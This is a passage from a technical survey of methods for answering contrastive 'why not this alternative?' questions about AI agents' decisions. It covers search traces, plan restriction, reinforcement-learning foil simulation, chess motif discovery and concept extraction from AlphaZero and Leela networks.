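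The explainer works without a question about a foil. It uses rules to select the most informative facts, then fills in templates that combine reasons for the chosen move with reasons against the others. In a position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the agent chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates. The explanation includes this fact and adds that the move with the highest estimate did slightly worse on another statistic that guides the search, the average result of simulations in which a move occurs at any later point. A commentator who looked only at the board would probably have missed this reason.

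The same explanation shows how statistics can mislead. It describes the position as balanced, yet it lists 89 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses, and a position with 89 winning moves isn't balanced. The cause is probably small samples, since the agent had 221 moves to choose from and gave 1,111 of its 4,671 iterations to the one it picked. Another move in the data had only five visits, which is too few to call a move a "highly likely loss".

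Kowalski and colleagues present sample explanations but do not test whether they are accurate or useful. They find their template sentences repetitive and too technical. They also warn that each enhancement can change how the search behaves, which makes consistent explanations harder to write. For example, the explanation of the Gomoku move is faithful only for an agent that uses the extra statistic in its search.

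### Agents that follow stored plans

Some agents choose from a library of stored plans instead of searching. Programmers call these belief-desire-intention agents, and Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent is one. Each plan has a trigger, a list of conditions and a list of actions. The agent can log every change in its beliefs and every plan it selects. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) applies the trace-based view to these logs.

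In their main example, a household robot's owner asks for a beer. The robot goes to the fridge and orders five beers online, and the owner asks why it did that rather than get one from the fridge. The method has four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the order. This plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it.
2. Find a stored plan that contains the foil, getting a beer. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most like those of the actual plan.
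3. List the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the actual plan doesn't. In set notation, this is Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan), where Pre stands for a plan's trigger and conditions.
4. Search the log backwards for the last event that made each of those conditions false.

The important condition here is that the fridge contains a beer. The foil's plan also requires that the robot isn't already holding one, but that condition was met. The log records when the robot dropped its belief that a beer was available. The explanation consists of that event, the selection of the ordering plan and the order itself. It is short because the third step removes conditions that both plans share, such as being at the fridge.

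Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on two other scenarios of their own but didn't test it with users. In one, a self-driving car turns left instead of right after a report of heavy traffic. The method finds the event in which the car drops its belief that the route goes right. By itself, this event shows little more than that the car had changed its route. The useful reason is the traffic report, which comes earlier in the log. The method can trace an event back to an earlier cause only if the log contains enough information to link them.

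A log of an agent's moves doesn't show which alternatives the agent considered. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) recorded an agent's moves in 100 games of a small version of checkers, extracted patterns from them and had GPT-5 explain why the agent dismissed certain moves. But the log contains only moves the agent played, so the agent had chosen each "dismissed" move in at least one game. The resulting report dismisses one of these moves for earning no points, then recommends it as preparation for earning seven.

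### Infeasible and worse

Ex-Plan explains a rejection by showing that the foil was infeasible, meaning that the agent's own rules didn't allow it. A search usually rejects a foil because it is worse, meaning that the agent could have taken it but valued another action more highly. In the chess position from the first section, White's rook can't capture the knight on a3 because rooks don't move that way, and we can explain this without comparing the capture with any other move. The rook can capture the pawn on d5, so explaining why the program didn't do that requires comparing that capture with a better move.

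If both the actual plan and the foil's plan were applicable, Ex-Plan can't explain why the agent chose one over the other. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this and say the log would also have to record the reason for the selection, such as a priority or a tie-breaking rule.

The transport explainer can give both kinds of answer, but it tests for efficiency only if the foil breaks no hard limit, so it can leave out a reason the dispatcher needs. If it reports that vehicle 1 would be too full, the dispatcher might move a passenger to another vehicle and then find that the planner still rejects vehicle 1 because it would arrive late. The capacity problem was real, but fixing it only made the foil possible, not the best option.

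When the future is uncertain, the two kinds of rejection can overlap. Vehicle 1 might have room now, but later requests might push it over capacity in one of 150 simulated futures. The capacity formula would then be false, although a dispatcher would probably call the vehicle risky rather than unavailable.

### Trees that are too large and too abstract

One objection to the trace-based view is that nobody can read the trace. Baier and Kaisers agree that trees with thousands of nodes are hard to follow even for the people who design the search, and impossible for a chess student to follow during a game. They propose cutting the tree down and summarising what remains. The smallest version for a why-not question has only three situations: the current one, the one the fact leads to and the one the foil leads to.

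Bustin and Goldman use information theory to address the same problem in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024). They simplify the tree and extract quantities for use in explanations, some of which the program can calculate with little computation during the search. For why-not questions, though, any method that keeps only the most important parts of a tree might remove a foil with five visits, because it had little influence on the search. An explainer has to keep the foil's branch anyway, because someone asked about it.

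The other objection is that a tree contains numbers rather than ideas. A student can't learn what is wrong with B from "B averaged 0.2 over five visits". Baier and Kaisers respond by counting events that players already understand, such as losing a piece or reaching a particular square. Someone has to choose these events in advance, and Baier and Kaisers leave finding them automatically to future work. The problem is smaller in transport because dispatchers already understand lateness and full vehicles. Kowalski and colleagues add no such concepts, which partly explains why their output is so technical.

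Adding familiar events makes a trace easier to understand but weakens the claim that the explanation comes from the search alone. The agent might lose a piece in 80% of the simulations that begin with B, but if it counts only wins and losses, it never used the capture as a reason. The capture may have caused the agent to lose those games, or it may have happened in games the agent was losing anyway. The percentage accurately describes the branch, but it doesn't by itself establish that the agent rejected B because it would lose a piece.

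Baier and Kaisers themselves describe a case in which the trace isn't enough. A chess student asks why the program suggests such a timid move when it could capture the queen. The capture leads to such an obviously bad exchange that the program's chess knowledge steered it away from spending any time on the move. The trace can show that the program ignored the capture, but not what is wrong with it. Baier and Kaisers propose running a second search focused on the capture and comparing the results with the original choice. The new search might show that the student was right. They caution that this wouldn't make the original search unreasonable, since it may have used its limited time well.

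## The view that the alternative should be planned out and compared

Baier and Kaisers treat a second search as a fallback for when the first yields too little information about the foil. Other researchers start with the second search, reasoning that someone who asks "why not B?" usually wants to know what is wrong with B, and that the way to find out is to build the best plan containing B and compare it with the plan the agent chose. A warehouse manager deciding whether to overrule a planner needs to know how much longer B would take, and learning that the planner gave B only five simulations doesn't help with that.

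A new plan can also supply reasons that the trace lacks. In the small tree from earlier, a new search of B alone would find the stronger reply, b2, and give B a value of 0.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, worked this view out in detail. Their planner starts from a model of the task, which lists the possible actions with their conditions, effects and durations, the starting situation, the goal and a measure of cost. Answering a question takes six steps:

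1. The person fills in a template, such as "Why is action A not used in the plan, rather than being used?"
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint, here "the plan must contain A".
3. It adds the constraint to the model.
4. The same planner solves the restricted model, and a separate program checks that the new plan is valid in the original one.
5. The program shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and highlights the actions that it added, removed or rescheduled.
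6. The person stops there or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

The planner needs no changes. To force action A, the program adds a new fact to the goal, "A has been done", that only A can make true. To forbid A, it starts with the fact "A has not been done", which A would delete, and requires that fact to hold at the end.

If Π is the model and φ the constraint, every plan for the restricted model Π × φ is also a plan for Π. Writing C* for the cost of the cheapest plan, this gives

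C*(Π × φ) ≥ C*(Π)

The difference in quality between the original plan and a plan that must include the foil, the rejected action, measures how much is lost by requiring that action. But real planners often stop before they find an optimal plan, so the plan with the foil can turn out better than the original.

### Two robots in a warehouse

In Krarup and colleagues' example, six shelves stand in a ring. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, must move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf. Only one robot fits at a shelf. The cost of a plan is the time it takes.

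In the planner's solution, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves out of the way, while Jerry carries both pallets. Tom reaches shelf 6 after three minutes, so a person might ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2. The program adds the constraint that Tom must load pallet 2 and plans again.

| Event | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both shelves are ready | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
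| Pallet 1 is on shelf 6 | 12.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Pallet 2 is on shelf 1 | 20 minutes | 20.5 minutes |
| Total cost | 20 minutes | 23.5 minutes |

Tom still has to set up shelf 1 first, then return to shelf 6 for the pallet. Jerry waits nearby with pallet 1 until Tom has gone. The foil adds 3.5 minutes because the robots get in each other's way.

The answer changes if the person asks why Tom set up shelf 6 at minute 3 instead of loading pallet 2. Here the program keeps the plan up to that point, swaps the action and plans onward. No solution exists from there, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up. The same alternative is therefore either slightly slower or impossible, depending on how much of the original plan the program has to keep.

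Krarup and colleagues don't try to explain why a restricted model has no solution. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that explains this by listing the conflicting goals and the sets of goals the person could give up to make the task solvable.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4 and nobody uses it. This makes the suggestion look bad without showing whether it could have been useful. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to a goal, the planner produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and picks it up again.

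### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions a system should handle, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, including 157 "why" questions, six "what" and five "how". The researchers classed 151 of them (about 90%) as contrastive and local, meaning they concerned a particular decision in the plan, and these fell into seven types.

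| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 |
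| Why does A not happen within a certain period, rather than happening then? | 2 |

The instructions for two of the animations limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which would favour "why" questions. But participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions were still "why" questions.

The 90% figure depends more on how the researchers counted. When a participant named no foil, the researchers assumed the foil was not doing the action, so they treated a plain "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?". Only 35 questions named another action that should have taken A's place.

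### Tests of the method

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the full comparison, and half saw the two plans side by side without highlighting. The first group asked more questions on average (5.1 against 3.7) and was more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3). The reported p-value is about one in ten million, which is too small for a comparison of 20 people. The test probably treated each person's several ratings as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

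Both groups received second plans, so the study shows the benefit of highlighting the differences rather than of planning out the foil. Some participants also wanted the system to explain the logic behind a decision or argue for one option over another. A person given a list of changed actions still has to work out that Tom was blocking Jerry.

Computing the second plan was usually quick. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about standard planning problems and gave the planner three minutes per question, or six for questions about one hard problem. For every problem, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. The planner found no solution in time for 86 of the questions, including 30 of the 120 that forbade an action. Such a failure is a poor answer to "why not?" because it doesn't show whether the foil is impossible or the planner needed more time.

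The researchers also tested long conversations by adding up to twelve constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes with all twelve constraints added. In most of the others, a single constraint caused the failure, rather than a gradual build-up.

### When the person has a different model of the task

If a person expects B because they are wrong about the task, a second plan may only puzzle them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose correcting the mistake directly. Their example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem would expect it to move without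 tucking in its arm. The explanation is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

Formally, the explanation changes the person's model into a new model M such that

C(π, M) = C*(M)

where π is the robot's plan. In other words, the robot's plan is now as cheap as any plan in the person's own model. This deals with every foil at once, including ones the person hasn't mentioned. To keep the explanation short, the program searches for the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

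The shortest explanation can fail once the person learns more. After hearing it, they still don't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking in the arm lowers it automatically. If they then learn only the first fact, the robot's plan will look wrong again because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it in this way, but monotonic explanations are longer.

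The method assumes that the robot knows what the person believes and that the person can work out the best plan from those beliefs. Krarup and colleagues assume neither. They also point out that two parties with the same model can disagree because the plan is hard to follow, or because they want different things from it. In their system, the person finds the source of the disagreement by asking questions.

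### When the person and the system share no vocabulary

Both methods need a model written in terms the person understands. A program that plays a video game may have only a simulator, which can show that an action fails but not why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build explanations for such systems from concepts the person supplies, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". They train a classifier for each concept to detect whether it is true in a given game state.

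In a modified version of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent plans to jump over a skull and reach a key at a total cost of 20. A person proposes a complete alternative plan, and the simulator shows whether it fails or has a higher total cost.

Suppose the person suggests walking left instead of jumping, but walking left fails because the skull is in the way. The program lists every concept that is false at that moment, perhaps "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". It then samples other states in which walking left works. If the agent can walk left in one of them without holding the key, the key isn't a requirement, so the program removes it from the list. Once it has also removed the ladder, it answers that walking left requires no skull on the left.

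If the person suggests attacking the skull, the plan works but costs too much. The program samples states with a skull on the left and records the lowest cost of attacking among them. The resulting explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This is a bound, like those in an alpha-beta trace, but the program computed it from samples after the decision.

A concept can survive the sampling by chance, especially if it is true in most states, so the program attaches a confidence to each explanation. In Sreedharan and colleagues' tests, it found the expected reason every time, but its average confidence was only 0.50 for the three foils on the game's first screen because the relevant concepts were common there. In 19 of 20 responses in their user study, participants preferred an explanation that named the missing requirement to one that only pointed out the failed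 action and where it happened. For costs, participants preferred the concept-based explanation to a list of each action's cost in 14 of 20 responses.

### Trained agents

In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards to learn a policy, which determines the action it takes in each situation. An agent that acts directly from its policy leaves no search trace, so simulating the foil is one of the few ways to learn about the foil's consequences.

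van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, introduced an early method of this kind. Their example agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A person asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the foil into a second policy by adding a bonus to the values of the suggested actions:

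Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the learned value of action a in situation s, Q_I is the bonus and Q_f is the value that guides the second policy. The rewards used to compute the bonus are multiplied by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the starting situation. This factor is 0.37 at distance σ, 0.02 at 2σ and practically zero at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The authors prefer this to forcing the actions because it lets the agent depart from the suggestion when something else brings more reward in the long run.

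The program simulates the learned policy and the foil, then translates the results into events such as entering the forest or falling into a trap. The simplest explanation lists only the events unique to the learned policy. If that policy reaches the goal through the forest while the foil ends in a trap, the explanation mentions the forest and the goal but omits the trap, which is what is wrong with the foil. A longer version also lists the events unique to the foil, so it includes the trap.

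In a pilot study with 82 participants, people preferred explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of single actions. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action in the study's simple grid was usually obvious, so it needed little explanation.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to accept a wider range of foils. Its agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and tries to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. An operator can ask about a specific action ("set pump 1 to 2.5"), a style of behaviour ("be more conservative") or a different controller, for which a language model writes the code. For a conservative foil with a setting of 0.3, the pump voltage moves 30% of the way towards the agent's choice at each step. If the agent jumps from 2 volts to 4, the foil's voltage rises to 2.6 volts and then 3.02.

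With GPT-4.1 and a few examples, the system picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. With the smallest model and no examples, it was right for 85%. These figures measure whether the system interpreted the question correctly. The researchers judged the explanations only by inspecting examples. In one example, the level in a lower tank first moved away from its new target, and the question was what would have happened with the opposite pump behaviour. The simulation showed that this would have reduced the problem in that tank but worsened it in the other, making control worse overall.

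### What happens after the foil

A simulation of B has to assume how the agent acts afterward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definition of an action's value as the expected total reward for taking that action and then following a particular policy. B's value therefore depends on which policy is specified.

Suppose a trained delivery agent chooses route A, which takes 20 minutes, and a driver asks why it didn't turn off onto route B. Five minutes after the turn, route B reaches a junction the agent rarely saw in training. From there, the fastest road takes 12 minutes, but the agent's policy would choose one that takes 30. The driver would have kept to side streets, which take 18 minutes from the junction.

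| Assumption about what follows the turn | Time for B | Answer to "why not B?" |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible route | 17 minutes | There is no good reason, since B is 3 minutes faster |
| The agent's own policy | 35 minutes | B is 15 minutes slower |
| The driver's plan | 23 minutes | B is 3 minutes slower |

All three answers are correct under their own assumptions. If the agent learned its values from its own driving, 35 minutes is probably closest to what made it avoid B. The 17-minute figure is more useful to someone choosing a route, and it shows a weakness in the agent.

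The methods in this section make different assumptions about how the alternative would continue. Krarup and colleagues ask the planner for the best plan it can find, and Sreedharan and colleagues have the person specify the whole alternative. In the examples Kim and colleagues show, the foil lasts 200 seconds, or ten decisions, and then the trained policy takes over again. An explanation should state its assumption, because readers could take "B would take 35 minutes" as a fact about the road when the figure also depends on that assumption.

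### What would have happened and what the agent considered

The main objection to this view is that a second plan shows what would have happened rather than what the agent considered. For the crude chess program from the first section, an explanation based on a new search would cite the checkmate on e1, which had no part in the decision. A trained agent may not have considered the future at all. In van der Waa and colleagues' method, the simulations can come from a separate model that the agent never used.

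Krarup and colleagues accept that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process, but they have practical reasons for their approach. Their system treats the planner as a separate service, so an organisation can keep the planner and model it already trusts. They also describe a drilling automation project in which people first asked general questions to check the model and, once they trusted it, asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. And a person may have preferences that the model leaves out, so trying alternatives can lead to a plan that suits them better.

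If the planner always finds the lowest-cost plan, there is also a better reason than convenience to plan out the alternative and compare it. Such a planner would have chosen B if B had a lower cost, so B's higher cost helps explain the rejection, even if the search never worked out the full plan for B. Sreedharan and colleagues explicitly assume such a planner and set aside how the algorithm reached its decision.

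Most planners for large problems offer no such guarantee. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, randomly chosen constraints sometimes led to better plans on the harder problems. In the most extreme case, replacing one action cut the length of a plan from 256 to 171. If someone had asked why the planner didn't use the replacement, the comparison would have shown that it should have. Explaining why the planner didn't use it would require a record of the original search.

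## The view that an explanation should name the idea that separates two moves

Some researchers want an explanation to name an idea that holds after one move but not after the other, and that carries over to new positions. Explanations based on a recorded search or a second plan give particulars, such as a line of moves, a cost or a percentage. In the chess position from the first section, such an explanation might be that taking the pawn allows checkmate on e1, which applies only to that position. A player who learns the more general idea, that a king shut in behind its own pawns needs a guard on the back row, can avoid the same mistake in many others.

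The case for this view is strongest when nothing dramatic happens in either line. A chess program may rate one move a full pawn better than another, even though both lines end several moves later with equal material and no threats. A learner can play through both lines and still not see what the better move gained.

### Turning an idea into a test

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes a way to test such ideas automatically. Each idea, which the paper calls a motif, is written as a short program that takes a position and returns true or false. "The player to move has more material" is a motif. A motif that answers "why A rather than B?" should be true of the positions that A leads to and false of those that B leads to.

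Their test uses 100 positions from master games. In each, Stockfish values the best move at 0.75 to 1.25 pawns and the alternative at least 0.75 pawns lower. Press and Golubev leave out forced mates because the mating line is already an explanation. Stockfish then plays on from both moves, branching into several plausible continuations, and the researchers keep only quiet positions, with no check and no obvious capture to be made. This gives three groups for each starting position:

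- 12 positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage
- 12 negatives, which follow the weaker move
- 8 nearby negatives, which follow the best move and share almost all of a good continuation, until the player makes a weaker move near the end and loses the advantage

The nearby negatives rule out motifs that fit by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the other negatives. But the pawn is still on d6 after the player has thrown the advantage away, so it can't be what made the position good.

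The system under test is given four positives and four negatives, but no nearby negatives. Press and Golubev then test its motif on eight unseen positions from each of the three groups. Suppose the motif is true of 7 of the 8 positives, false of 6 of the 8 negatives and false of only 1 of the 8 nearby negatives. Its accuracies are 87.5%, 75% and 12.5%, and its generalization score is the lowest of these, 12.5%. An average would be 58%, which would hide that the motif doesn't distinguish a kept advantage from a lost one.

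The scores are more useful for comparing motifs with each other than as percentages of a perfect result. A function that flipped a coin for every position would score about 35% on average, because its mistakes would be spread over all three groups. Real motifs can score much lower, since they are often wrong about a whole group at once. For example, a motif that is true of everything that follows the best move scores zero.

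### How BinProp finds and ranks motifs

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), builds a library of motifs before it explains any move. A language model proposes a motif, a program tests it, and the model sees the result before proposing another. This happens 100 times. The test set contains 100,000 positions in which the player to move is winning and 100,000 in which that player is losing. The usefulness of a motif f is the difference between how often it is true of each:

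Δ(f) = P(f is true | winning) − P(f is true | losing)

Having more material is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif only if its Δ is above one percentage point.

BinProp also rejects near-duplicates. If more than 70% of the winning positions that satisfy a new motif also satisfy an old one, BinProp replaces the old motif if the new one has a higher Δ and otherwise rejects the new one. For example, one model proposed the motif of having more pieces other than pawns. In all 10,870 winning positions that satisfied it, the player also had more material. Its Δ of 9.7 points was no higher than that of the existing material motif, so BinProp rejected it.

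To explain a choice, BinProp tests each motif in the library on the eight positions it is given. A motif's fit is the lower of the share of positives where it is true and the share of negatives where it is false. BinProp then ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and picks the top three. Suppose a motif about having a better position with equal material has a Δ of 12 points and a fit of 75%, and one about having the only pair of bishops has a Δ of 4.4 points and a fit of 100%. They score 9 and 4.4, so the first ranks higher even though it fits this choice less well.

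Finally, a script turns the facts that made the motif true into sentences, which a language model rewrites to be easier to read. The generalization score measures only the code, not the wording that a person reads.

### Results on 100 positions

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with asking the same language model directly for three motifs. The table gives average generalization scores, with gains calculated before rounding.

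| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 26.5 (22.0 to 31.1) |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 24.2 (21.0 to 27.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 16.9 (13.2 to 20.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 18.2 (14.7 to 21.8) |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 13.7 (8.9 to 18.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 14.4 (10.5 to 18.4) |
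| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 7.2 (4.0 to 10.3) |

The models that answered directly mostly picked out details of the board. For one position, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This description fit the examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

BinProp improved the average for all eight models, though the interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro includes zero. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model that answers directly works from eight positions, while BinProp's library has already passed a test on 200,000 positions. It is also unclear how much the feedback contributes. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier results, although Press and Golubev ran each version only once.

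Some of the improvement may come from the scale itself. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. A motif like that often switches between true and false from one position to the next, which by itself could move its score from zero towards the 35% scored by a coin. It also gives a learner several ideas instead of one. But the scale can't explain all of the improvement, since Opus 5 scored nearly as high with a library in which 20 of the 30 motifs concern a single idea.

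Among motifs that fit the eight example positions, picking one at random worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking formula (24.0% against 23.3% for GLM-5.2). When BinProp ignored the examples and ranked motifs by Δ alone, Qwen3.5's score fell to 1.6%. Several motifs that fit the examples may therefore separate the same two moves equally well, and there is no particular basis for treating the one shown to the reader as the reason.

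Two other methods of explaining chess moves did poorly on this test with Fable 5. One, which writes commentary from a fixed list of 21 chess concepts, scored 5.1%. The other, adapted from a method that writes plans for people to follow when playing, scored 2.4%. Neither produces motifs, so a language model first had to turn their text into code.

BinProp also raised the scores of all eight models in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In draughts it raised the scores of seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

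### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct questioning. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, and the player chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. The players didn't know which method had produced each explanation.

The fifteen players made 232 choices and preferred BinProp in 59.9% of them. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is also compatible with no preference. Ten of the players chose BinProp more often than the alternative. Players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were hard to tell apart.

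The result looks stronger on questions where everyone agreed. Players preferred BinProp in 74.6% of those choices, but there were only 71, and the interval of 48.4% to 94.7% still includes 50%. The evidence is slightly better for the generalization score. Players chose the explanation with the higher score 77.5% of the time on the unanimous questions, with an interval of 52.9% to 95.2%, and 60.8% of the time over all questions, with an interval that just includes 50%.

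Press and Golubev also checked whether motifs with higher scores contain more knowledge of chess. They drew many sets of ten motifs and built a simple evaluator from each set, which assigns every motif a weight and adds up the weights of those that are true. They then tested each evaluator on pairs of continuations, one from Stockfish's best move and one from a weaker move, and counted how often it scored the best move's continuation higher. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Some correlation was to be expected, because the generalization score also rewards motifs that separate continuations Stockfish judges good from those it judges bad. But an evaluator has to combine its motifs into a single score, so the result suggests that high-scoring motifs are useful for judging positions as well as for passing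 the test.

### Why a teacher may accept this and an auditor may not

All of this evidence concerns soundness. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well ideas separate favourable positions from unfavourable ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish chooses moves by searching and evaluating positions with a neural network, and neither the search nor the network needs to contain anything that corresponds to a motif. The continuations also come from new searches that Stockfish runs to build the explanation.

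A chess teacher can accept that limit, because an idea that works in new positions helps the student play better regardless of how the program chose its move. If three motifs separate A from B equally well, the teacher can choose the one the student is ready for.

An auditor wants to predict what the agent will do next time, so the explanation has to name an idea that the agent responds to. An unguarded back row separates the two captures in the first section, for example, but an auditor can't use it to predict the moves of the crude program, which counted only captured material.

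The difference is clearest when the chosen move was a mistake. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand moved a pawn to d4, while Stockfish would have moved one to c4. BinProp can find what c4 achieves that d4 doesn't, but it can't show why Anand chose d4.

### Looking for ideas inside the playing network

The idea would have to come from the agent to be useful to an auditor. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, first released in 2023, that looks for ideas, or concepts, in AlphaZero's network. When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The method represents a concept as a vector v of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept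 is present in the position.

To find v, they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and a line that it rejected. With z⁺ for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, they look for the v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The chosen line gives (4, 1) and then (5, 3), and the rejected line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) works because 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step because 1 is less than 2. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must also require a minimum difference. Keeping the total small forces most entries of v to zero, which is meant to remove irrelevant information. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans meant to prevent something.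 They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero may have chosen between those arbitrarily.

This is a contrast between fact and foil that uses the recorded search, so it starts closer to the decision than BinProp does. But one of the layers has 16,384 numbers, and with so many available, some vector will separate almost any handful of lines. Most of the work therefore falls to two filters:

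1. A concept must be teachable. Schut and colleagues take an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom finds the right move in positions illustrating the concept, train it on some of those positions and test it on others. This step, including the search for a suitable student, removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. A concept must be new to people. Activations from AlphaZero's games must reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games do. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

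Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles and solved a new set. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so its results don't show whether the grandmasters learned a concept or only learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think it is less likely with players at this level, and they call the study a proof of concept.

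In one of the puzzles, a natural foil is the grandmaster's move, which put White's bishop on e3 at once. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first, so that a black pawn would advance to h6 and drive it back to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas without the pawn on h6 the same trade would leave White losing.

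This is a clear difference between two moves, but people worked it out from AlphaZero's lines. The method produces example positions without a written description, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of this concept have in common. Nobody can yet describe the concept with confidence, but it does come from inside the agent, whereas the idea BinProp supplies can be described but has no link to the agent's reasoning.

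### Separating shared features from distinguishing ones

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart's dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the positions that activate it most.

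Poupart divides the dictionary into shared features, c, and distinguishing features, d. The autoencoder sees the starting position together with a later position from a good line, and then with one from a worse line. Training penalises it by

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term adds up the differences in each shared feature's activity between the two cases. The second multiplies each distinguishing feature's activity in one case by its activity in the other. A shared feature with activities of 2 and 3 adds 1 to the penalty, and a distinguishing feature with the same activities adds 6. A distinguishing feature that is active in only one case adds nothing. Ideally, the shared features describe the starting position and the distinguishing features describe what separates the two plans.

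Poupart's sanity checks suggest that this worked only slightly. A simple classifier tried to tell from the features whether a position came from a good line or a worse one. Its F1 score, which combines how many good positions it finds with how often it is right about them, was 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the shared ones. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common. (The paper's text reports that the shared features did better, but its figures show the opposite.)

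Some features were plainly not ideas. One responded mostly to the corner square a1, and others to a single line of play, like entries in a lookup table. Poupart also presents features that seem to represent threats by rooks and the protection of pieces, but chose these examples by hand. On the project's web page, Poupart leaves a proper benchmark to future work and considers dropping the automatic method for grouping features.

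### Later findings about what the network uses

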